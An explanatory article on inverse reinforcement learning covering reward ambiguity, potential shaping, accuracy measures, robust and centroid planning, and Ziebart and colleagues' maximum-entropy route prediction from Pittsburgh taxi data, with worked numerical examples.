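# Inverse reinforcement learning: why accurate inference, generalisation, prior knowledge and scale are hard

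## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and four difficulties in doing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is the inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, whether or not it acts well, and the algorithm that infers its reward the learner. A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert's situations and actions. The expert is often a person driving, flying or walking, and researchers use the inferred reward to train a machine for the same task or to predict what the person will do next.

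Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, introduce the problem with car B merging from an entry ramp onto a congested freeway, where car A is in the adjacent lane. To merge safely, B has to reach the end of the ramp after A. An engineer could write a reward by hand that gives +1 when B's action near the junction brings its speed closer to A's and −1 when it widens the difference. This reward leaves out the safe distance behind A and the gap to whoever is following A, and the engineer would have to balance each addition against the rest by trial and error. For driving in general, the list of additions has no obvious end. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of having to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. IRL can instead infer these weights from existing recordings of real driving.

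### Why not just copy the actions?

The simplest way to use the recordings is to skip the reward and imitate the drivers directly. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a rule from situations to actions with ordinary supervised learning, much as one would train an image classifier. It is often effective, but its best-known weakness is that small errors compound (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). A cloned driver that brakes slightly late ends up slightly too close to car A, where few of the recorded drivers were, so its next action is a worse guess.

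Such failures alone are a weak argument for IRL. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, attributes them to factors such as data coverage and training choices, not to supervised learning itself. The DAgger algorithm, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, also offers a remedy that involves no reward. The cloned policy runs for a while, the expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset.

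The better argument, made by Arora and Doshi, is that if the brakes respond less predictably than they did during recording, a copied rule probably becomes unusable, whereas the reward still describes what the driver wants and the learner can use it to plan again. The evidence for this is mixed. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (a different survey with the same main title), discuss experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed, estimating the reward added error and direct copying did better. IRL did better when the reward was simple or the environment changed. In later work, the same researchers found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards, given a good representation of both the reward and the environment.

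### The decision model

Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states S, such as the positions and speeds of the two cars;
- a set of actions A, such as braking or accelerating;
- the dynamics T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

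A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a starting state is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

V^π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

An optimal policy has the highest value that any policy can reach from every state.

Suppose the driver of car B gets a reward of −1 for each time step of braking, 10 for settling in behind A, and 5 for squeezing in ahead of A. The driver can brake for two steps and merge behind A on the third, or squeeze in at once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, braking has the value −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, against 5 for squeezing in, so the driver brakes. With γ = 0.5, the value of braking falls to −1 − 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 1, so the driver squeezes in. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can misread the driver's preferences.

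A common simplification builds the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a state or action:

R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

Here φ is the list of features and w the list of unknown weights. The merging driver has three features (braking, merging behind, squeezing in ahead) with weights (−1, 10, 5). A policy's feature expectations μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of each feature. For the braking manoeuvre they are (1 + 0.9, 0.81, 0) = (1.9, 0.81, 0), and multiplying by the weights gives 6.2 again. In general, V^π = w·μ(π). Without knowing w, a learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations by adding up the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging the totals.

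Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive from this that a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same expected reward under the true weights, whatever those are. Imitating the expert well is therefore easier than inferring the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea and showed that its policy performs close to the expert under the expert's true reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

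### Guess, plan, compare, update

Many IRL methods share a template, which Arora and Doshi set out in five steps. The learner models the expert's behaviour as the solution of an MDP with an unknown reward, then makes an initial guess at that reward. It solves the MDP to find the behaviour that the guess implies, and changes the guess to shrink the gap between that behaviour and the demonstrations. It repeats these two steps until the gap is small enough.

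The merging example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose every recorded driver brakes and merges behind A, and the learner starts from the weights (−3, 10, 5), which penalise braking too heavily. With these weights, braking has a value of −5.7 + 8.1 = 2.4 and squeezing in has a value of 5, so the learner plans to squeeze in, with feature expectations (0, 0, 1). The feature expectations of the demonstrations are (1.9, 0.81, 0). A simple update adds the difference, (1.9, 0.81, −1), to the weights, giving (−1.1, 10.81, 4). Braking now has a value of about 6.7, against 4 for squeezing in, so the plan matches the recordings and the loop stops, even though these weights are not the driver's.

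Methods differ mainly in how they measure the gap and how they choose among rewards that close it. They usually share the planning step inside the loop, often called the inner loop. In this example, that step compared two manoeuvres. In a realistic problem, it is a full planning or reinforcement learning run, and the learner needs a new run each time its guess at the reward changes.

### Experts who slip

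The loop as described assumes an expert that always takes the best action. If most drivers brake and one careless driver squeezes in, the only rewards under which all of them act optimally are those that make the two manoeuvres exactly equal in value.

Much of the field therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, which chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(η Q(s, a))

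Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then continuing in the same soft-optimal way. The number η is the inverse of the temperature, which measures how random the expert's choices are. If the driver faces a single choice between the manoeuvres worth 6.2 and 5, the chance of braking is 77% at η = 1, 99.8% at η = 5 and 53% at η = 0.1.

The same expert can also be described as maximising its expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices, with 1/η as the weight on the bonus. Gleave and Toyer point out that this model gives every demonstration some probability and lets the learner treat poor actions as random mistakes. Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, assumes this kind of expert. But doubling every reward and halving η leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so the learner cannot determine both the scale of the reward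 and the temperature from demonstrations alone. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the temperature is known in their main results.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers posed a version of this question decades before anyone called it inverse reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, worked back from an optimal policy to the criterion it optimises, in some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices (in present terms, reward functions) under which a given control law is optimal, allowing that there might be more than one. Kalman solved the problem fully for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs.

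Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning. As Adams and colleagues summarise the proposal, the learner is given the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and a model of the environment. Russell hoped, among other things, for computational models of how animals and people behave, but gave no algorithm. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two need the expert's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. With all three, they encountered a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards all make the observed policy optimal. The engineering and machine learning lines of work have since merged, and Adams and colleagues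 regard "inverse optimal control" and "IRL" as now practically interchangeable terms.

### The four difficulties

Arora and Doshi name four difficulties that confront every method.

**Accurate inference** is hard because many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, while a small change to a reward function can lead to very different behaviour.

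**Generalisability.** Demonstrations usually cover a fraction of the possible states, but the learned reward should also be right for states and actions that nobody demonstrated, and when the task starts from a new state. One test is to withhold some demonstrations and check whether the learned policy predicts them.

**Sensitivity to prior knowledge.** The learner is given the features and the dynamics in advance, and errors in either distort the result. The features have to cover everything the expert cares about and distinguish between those concerns. A single feature for driving slowly cannot separate caution from a wish to save fuel. If a car's wheels slip and the assumed dynamics ignore this, the learner mistakes the effect of slipping for the driver's choice. Arora and Doshi see two options: get the prior knowledge right, which is often hard in practice, or make methods depend on it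 less.

**Disproportionate growth in computation and data.** The time needed to solve an MDP grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If position and speed have ten levels each, two cars have 10,000 possible states. Adding the car behind A raises this to a million, and each pass through the loop has to plan over all of them. The number of demonstrations needed (the sample complexity) also rises, because the expert has to cover a larger space.

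In their survey, Arora and Doshi define generalisability more narrowly than many researchers now do. Their definition covers new states under the old dynamics, such as a gap between cars that no recorded driver met, but not changes in the dynamics, such as ice on the ramp that alters the effect of the same braking. They treat robustness to such changes as an advantage of rewards over policies, while later work treats it as a problem in its own right. For Villin and colleagues, the aim of IRL is a reward that transfers across environments with differing dynamics, and they note that demonstrations from one fixed environment generally do not determine such a reward, even with a soft-optimal expert. A learner with unlimited recordings from a dry ramp may therefore still lack what it needs to plan on an icy one.

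The difficulties also affect one another. Arora and Doshi observe that when a reward generalises well, people are tempted to collect fewer demonstrations, since the learner can extrapolate to situations the demonstrations don't cover. But having fewer demonstrations makes the estimate of the reward less accurate, and the learner has to extrapolate from that estimate.

Assumptions involve a similar trade-off. Assuming that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of three features reduces the search from all functions on 10,000 states to three numbers, which removes much of the ambiguity. But if real drivers also watch the car behind A, no choice of the three weights can express that. The learner will still return an answer, and may, for instance, attribute the hurried merges to a strong dislike of braking. Replacing the three features with a neural network would relax the assumption, but a network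 typically has far more parameters and needs more data to fit them. Adding this third car to the model would address the error directly, but each round of planning would then have to cover a hundred times as many states.

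## A small grid world: many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell tested their methods on a five-by-five grid in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. An expert agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right square, where it stays. It chooses among the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction. Only the goal square carries a reward. The learner has to work out the rewards of all 25 squares from the dynamics and the expert's action in every square, which is far more information than a recording of human behaviour would provide.

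### Which rewards fit

Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state, and suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. The matrix P_a₁ has one row per state, which gives the probabilities of the next state under the expert's action, and P_a is the same matrix for an alternative action a. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP_a₁V. This rearranges to V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

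The expert acts optimally if no alternative action leads, on average, to more valuable next states. The reward of the current state plays no part in this comparison, because the expert collects it whichever action it takes. The condition is therefore P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every state, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of an optimal policy. Substituting the expression for V gives

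(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Ng and Russell proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when R satisfies this inequality for every alternative action. The rewards that satisfy it make up the feasible reward set. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, belongs to the set because it makes all actions equally good, so the left side is zero.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how large the set can be. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state, and both actions always work. With γ = 0.9, the expert switches from A and stays in B. The value of B is R(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R(B), and the value of A is R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B). In both states the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the condition is that B is worth at least as much as A:

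10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), or R(B) ≥ R(A)

Every reward function with R(B) at least as high as R(A) explains the behaviour. The expert may like B and be neutral about A (rewards of 1 and 0), find B slightly less awful than A (−99 and −100), or care about neither.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the same set geometrically. Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one inequality, whose boundary passes through the zero reward and divides the space of rewards in half. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every inequality. In the two-state world the two inequalities are the same, so half of all rewards satisfy them. If the expert switched in both states, one inequality would require B to be worth at least as much as A and the other would require the reverse, so only constant rewards would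 satisfy both. But whenever one reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as the same.

### Picking one of them

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the feasible reward that best separates the expert's policy from its rivals. For each state, take the smallest entry on the left side of the condition across the alternative actions. This is the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best one. The learner then solves

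maximise (sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

while satisfying the condition and keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. The cap is necessary because doubling a reward doubles its margins. The penalty, with an adjustable weight λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

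In the two-state world the margin is R(B) − R(A) in both states. With a cap of 1, the program maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If λ is below 2, the answer is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. If λ is above 2, both rewards are zero, which is the degenerate solution the program was meant to avoid. Suppose the expert's true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B. No value of λ makes them the unique answer, and they tie with other answers only when λ is exactly 2.

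The method worked better in the grid world. Figures from the original paper, reproduced in The Gradient, show the inferred reward becoming simpler as the penalty weight λ grows. The GitHub user Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward close to the true one. The penalty suited this problem because the true reward was zero in 24 of the 25 squares. But the program's only inputs are the policy and the dynamics, so it would have returned the same sparse reward if the expert had followed the same policy because of mild preferences among all 25 squares. Ng and Russell called their criteria heuristics.

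### Potential shaping

The feasible set grows further when rewards may depend on actions as well as states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that one can give any positive reward to the expert's action in each state and zero to all other actions. That reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it contains no more information than the policy.

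Another way to produce alternatives is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the starting state's appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

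Suppose the expert in the two-state world gets 1 for each step in B and nothing in A, and take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Switching from A to B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying in B earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, switching back to A earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9, and staying in A still earns 0. An agent with the original reward is rewarded for being in B, and one with the shaped reward is rewarded for arriving there and penalised for leaving, but both behave identically.

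The two rewards stop producing the same behaviour if someone rewires the controls so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. With the original reward, an agent in A presses "stay" and goes to B. With the shaped reward, stored as a table of states and actions, it keeps pressing "switch", collecting 9 each time without leaving A. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment only if the added reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The table does not meet this condition because its values assume the next states given by the old controls.

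### What a less-than-perfect expert reveals

A soft-optimal expert might seem more informative, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much it costs. The amount it reveals follows from a short derivation. Written in full, the soft-optimal choice rule is

π(a | s) = exp(η[Q(s, a) − v(s)])

where v(s), the soft value of the state, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + v(s). But Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]. Setting the two expressions equal gives

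r(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Cao and colleagues proved that v in this formula can be chosen freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, and v is that reward's value function. If the expert keeps visiting every state and trying every action, we can eventually learn π and the dynamics exactly by counting actions and transitions. But these counts don't determine v, even when η and γ are known.

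Take η = 1 and an expert in the two-state world (with the original controls) that makes the better choice 90% of the time. Here are two of the rewards that explain its behaviour exactly:

| Action | Frequency | Reward if v(A) = v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to B | 90% | −0.11 | −9.11 |
| Stay in A | 10% | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Stay in B | 90% | −0.11 | 0.89 |
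| Switch from B to A | 10% | −2.30 | 7.70 |

In the last column, the largest reward, 7.70, is for leaving B. The expert rarely leaves because returning to B would incur a penalty of 9.11. Someone who read these numbers as the expert's likes and dislikes would wrongly conclude that it prefers to leave B.

Cao and colleagues also count the missing information. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n free. The five-by-five grid has 100 unknown rewards and 75 independent action probabilities, which leaves 25 free numbers. More demonstrations give better estimates of the probabilities but don't reduce the number of free rewards.

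The free part, v(s) − γE[v(s′)], is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. For a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature, shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity in r(s, a). The reward is more ambiguous when the expert is perfectly optimal, because such an expert behaves the same way whether B is worth 1 or 100 per step. A soft-optimal expert would make fewer mistakes when B is worth 100.

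Letting the reward also depend on the next state adds another source of ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. When "up" sometimes carries the agent to the right, the learner can raise the reward for landing above and lower the reward for landing on the right, as long as the average stays the same. It can also give any reward to moves that never happen.

Extra assumptions can rule out some of these rewards. If the reward depends only on the state, both actions in a state must have the same reward, and the formula then gives v(B) − v(A) = log(0.9/0.1)/0.9 = 2.44 in the example. R(B) therefore exceeds R(A) by 2.44, and only an added constant remains unknown. The assumption may be wrong, for instance if switching takes effort. Here the data could sometimes reveal this, because a reward on states alone implies that the expert makes mistakes equally often in A and B. Cao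 and colleagues give general conditions under which such an assumption works. They also show that observing behaviour under the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment can leave only a constant unknown.

A learner can also choose a member of the family by convention. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule that always selects a single reward, which makes it possible to calculate how quickly an estimate of that reward improves with data. They note that the rule selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity.

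Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless for an application if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result there. Shaping is therefore harmless for planning in the original two-state world, but not after the rewiring. Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous, so processing the same policy more cleverly cannot recover the missing information.

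### How to measure accuracy

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure how much the learned reward differs from it. A large difference does not always lead to wrong behaviour. The shaped reward in the two-state world is off by up to 10 but produces exactly the right behaviour. Small differences are safer but can add up. An error of 0.01 at every step amounts to 0.1 over a run when γ = 0.9, and to 10 when γ = 0.999.

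Comparing actions is no more reliable. In a version of the grid world without random moves, going up and going right are equally good in the 16 squares outside the top row and the right-hand column, so two optimal policies can disagree in 16 of the 25 squares. Another policy could score 96% by matching the expert in 24 squares, yet never reach the goal because it pushes against the wall in the starting square.

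Inverse learning error avoids both problems by asking how much true value the learner loses. The researcher finds the best policy π̂ under the learned reward, then uses the true reward to calculate the values of π̂ and of the expert's policy π_E:

inverse learning error = ‖V^π_E − V^π̂‖

The bars denote the size of the difference across states. The harmless disagreements now add no error, and the policy stuck at the wall gets a large error. But the result applies only to a single environment. The shaped reward has an inverse learning error of zero in the original two-state world, but after the rewiring, an agent using this reward and starting in A earns nothing when it could have earned 9. The measure is also uninformative for a reward of zero everywhere, since the error then depends on how the planner breaks ties.

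Some distances are designed to compare the rewards themselves while ignoring differences that do not affect behaviour. Examples include EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) family. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC distances in its analysis. Both EPIC and STARC convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping, adjust for scale, and then measure how far apart the results are.

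One such standard form records how much an agent gains or loses by taking each action once and then following a fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. If the fixed policy is the expert's, the original reward in the two-state world gives 0 for the expert's two actions and −0.9 for the other two. The shaped reward gives the same four numbers, so the distance between the two rewards is zero.

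EPIC does not use the dynamics, so it also compares rewards for moves that may be impossible. STARC distances use the dynamics of a particular environment, and they bound how much harm a wrong reward can do there. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that does better under the learned reward cannot make the result much worse under the true reward, but if the distance is large, some such switch will. A STARC distance of zero in the original two-state world guarantees nothing after the rewiring. None of these measures can be calculated for a human expert whose true reward is unknown.

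### Acting without knowing which reward is right

Most IRL methods plan with whichever feasible reward they find, as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss across all feasible rewards. The loss depends on the task. For planning in a new environment, it is how much less value a policy achieves than the best policy there. For estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, it is the error in the estimate. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how little the data reveal for that task, so it can show that more data is needed before the learner acts.

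In the example, a simulated person, Alice, comes across balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. Her true rewards for them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner is not given these rewards and has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner has six pieces of evidence: one set of demonstrations, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between individual runs.

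The difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards compatible with this evidence. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could give an error of 1.64, so choosing the midpoint halves the worst-case error without any new information. The range still includes zero, so the evidence does not determine which policy Alice prefers.

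For planning in a new environment, the worst-case approach can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. In a companion paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead minimise the average loss over the feasible set. The value of a policy is proportional to the reward, so this amounts to planning once with the average feasible reward, which they call the centroid.

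Averaging requires choosing a weight for each reward, and even equal weights favour some policies over others. Suppose the learner in the two-state world considers all state rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely. Settling in A and settling in B then each have a one-half probability of being optimal. Staying put in both states, or switching in both, is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero, so the learner effectively rules out two of the four possible policies before seeing any data.

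Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual equal weighting can also favour some policies when rewards depend on actions. They correct this by limiting the values and the costs of mistakes that a reward implies, in place of the reward itself, so that each policy gets the same total weight. (Other choices of prior distribution raise issues of their own.)

For a soft-optimal expert, v ranges evenly on both sides of zero, so it averages out of the formula for r(s, a) and the centroid is log π(a | s) after rescaling. For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions. A learner can estimate either centroid from demonstrations without knowing the dynamics. If the learner's model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

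To test behaviour in a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow controls on ten-by-ten grids, so that "left" moved the agent right. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. An agent following the policy derived from this expert's centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited, even though those actions now had the opposite effect. Results for soft-optimal experts were similar.

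In the rewired two-state world, an agent planning with the centroid of the feasible rewards presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B, as the expert did, and ends up stuck in A. A cloned policy would do much the same, which weakens the case for inferring a reward. This behaviour is right if the expert liked pressing those buttons, but wrong if it wanted to be in B. If the learner instead assumes that rewards depend only on the state, the same demonstrations give a higher average feasible reward in B, so the agent presses "stay" in A and goes there.

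## Pittsburgh taxi drivers: learning from noisy behaviour

Drivers are less consistent than the expert in the grid world, which always took the same action in the same square. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite an earlier study in which 102 drivers took the fastest route, as defined by a commercial route planner, on only 35% of 2,517 trips. They also asked 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No route got more than eight votes, and 15 students changed their choice with conditions such as rush hour or snow. Four commercial map services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

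As with the merging drivers, a learner that assumes the expert is perfect can explain such varied choices only with a reward that gives all the chosen routes the same score.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm builds up a collection of policies and doesn't need any single reward to explain the expert's behaviour. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, plans the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Some random mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, so it earns nearly the same reward under the true weights.

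Suppose three equally long routes lead from A to B, and only route 3 uses a motorway. Drivers take the motorway on 60% of trips. If motorway use is the only feature, any mixture of routes that uses route 3 on 60% of trips matches the drivers, however it divides the other 40% between routes 1 and 2. It could send all of those trips along route 1, all along route 2, or half along each.

On a real map, many more patterns of driving can match the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

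### A probability for every route

In a second paper on the same taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the matching distributions with the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that is as spread out as the constraints allow. Let ζ be a path, f_ζ its total of each feature, and f̃ the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The learner solves

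maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a list θ for the features and a number c for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + c = 0, which rearranges to

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths

The normalising sum Z(θ) is called the partition function. The multipliers θ serve as reward weights, since θ·f_ζ is the total reward of a path. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. In the motorway example, 60% of trips use route 3 when exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 2) = 0.6, so θ = log 3 = 1.10. Routes 1 and 2 are each used for 20% of trips.

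With more features, the learner finds θ by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrations, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

or observed minus expected feature counts. If the search for the motorway weight starts at zero, the expected count is 1/3 and the observed count is 0.6, so the weight goes up. When the dynamics have no randomness, L has no lesser peaks on which the search could get stuck. At the top the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features.

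### Counting routes without listing them

The expected counts depend on every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. Suppose the motorway runs directly from A to B with a reward of −2, while another road leads from A to a junction C, where routes 1 and 2 split. The road to C and the two roads from C to B each have a reward of −1, so all three routes have a total reward of −2.

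The backward pass gives each place a number Z, which adds up exp(total reward) over all the ways to reach the destination from there:

- Z_B = 1
- Z_C = e⁻¹ × 1 + e⁻¹ × 1 = 0.74
- Z_A = e⁻¹ × 0.74 + e⁻² × 1 = 0.41

The partition function for trips from A to B, Z_A, is 0.41. The road to C contributes 0.27 of this, so a driver at A takes that road with probability 2/3 and the motorway with probability 1/3. The forward pass starts with one driver at A and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected traffic on each road: 2/3 of a driver reaches C, and 1/3 continues along each road from there. Multiplying the traffic on each road by that road's features gives the expected counts.

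The learner has to repeat both passes whenever θ changes, and this computation became a central problem when researchers at Google applied the same model to a worldwide road network. The originally published passes were also only approximate. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derived exact passes and found that they improved the learned rewards.

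### Label bias

Some earlier methods took the simpler approach of modelling each turn separately. They made the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and then following the best route. At A, both actions lead to a best route worth −2, so each has a probability of 50%. The drivers who go to C then split evenly between routes 1 and 2. Route 3 therefore gets 50% of the trips and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each, although all three are equally good. The path model gives each route a third.

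Ziebart and colleagues use this example to explain label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as sentences. The action-by-action model divides probability separately at each junction, so a route that passes through many junctions loses some probability at each one. As a result, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable. The bias also depends on the direction of travel. If the three routes reach B by separate roads, a driver making the return trip chooses among all three at once, and each has a probability of one third.

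Label bias affects the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose drivers use the three routes equally often. A learner with the path model concludes that they are indifferent to motorways. A learner with the action-by-action model solves exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 1) = 1/3, which gives θ = −0.69, and wrongly concludes that the drivers dislike motorways.

The path model can also be written as a rule for single actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Here, though, Q is the value of continuing in the same noisy way, as in the definition of a soft-optimal expert. A perfect planner would value C at −1, but its value here is log Z_C = −1 + log 2, where the extra log 2 comes from there being two ways onwards from C.

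This credit is not always deserved. If the map lists two nearly identical slip roads onto the motorway as separate routes, motorway routes become two out of four, and their share rises from a third to a half, even though drivers have no meaningful new choice. The path model therefore works best when drivers would regard the map's routes as different.

### The taxi study

The researchers logged the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a road map, divided them into about 13,000 trips, and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

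The model of Pittsburgh's roads had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Each destination defined a slightly different MDP, but all trips shared the same reward weights. The 22 features were the miles driven by road type, by speed class and by number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. To save time, the learning algorithm used only a limited set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

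Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination. One competing method, maximum margin planning, selects weights that make the demonstrated routes clearly better than the alternatives. It works poorly when drivers' choices are too inconsistent for such weights to exist.

| Model | Average overlap with the real route | Trips with at least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
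| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The path model's lead was statistically significant but small. Using the action-by-action model's weights to plan the highest-reward route, instead of taking that model's most probable route, raised its overlap to 77.74%, about one percentage point behind the path model. The path model had a larger lead on probability, giving the real routes nearly three times as much on a geometric average. Better route probabilities are useful for tasks such as guessing the destination of a driver who is halfway there.

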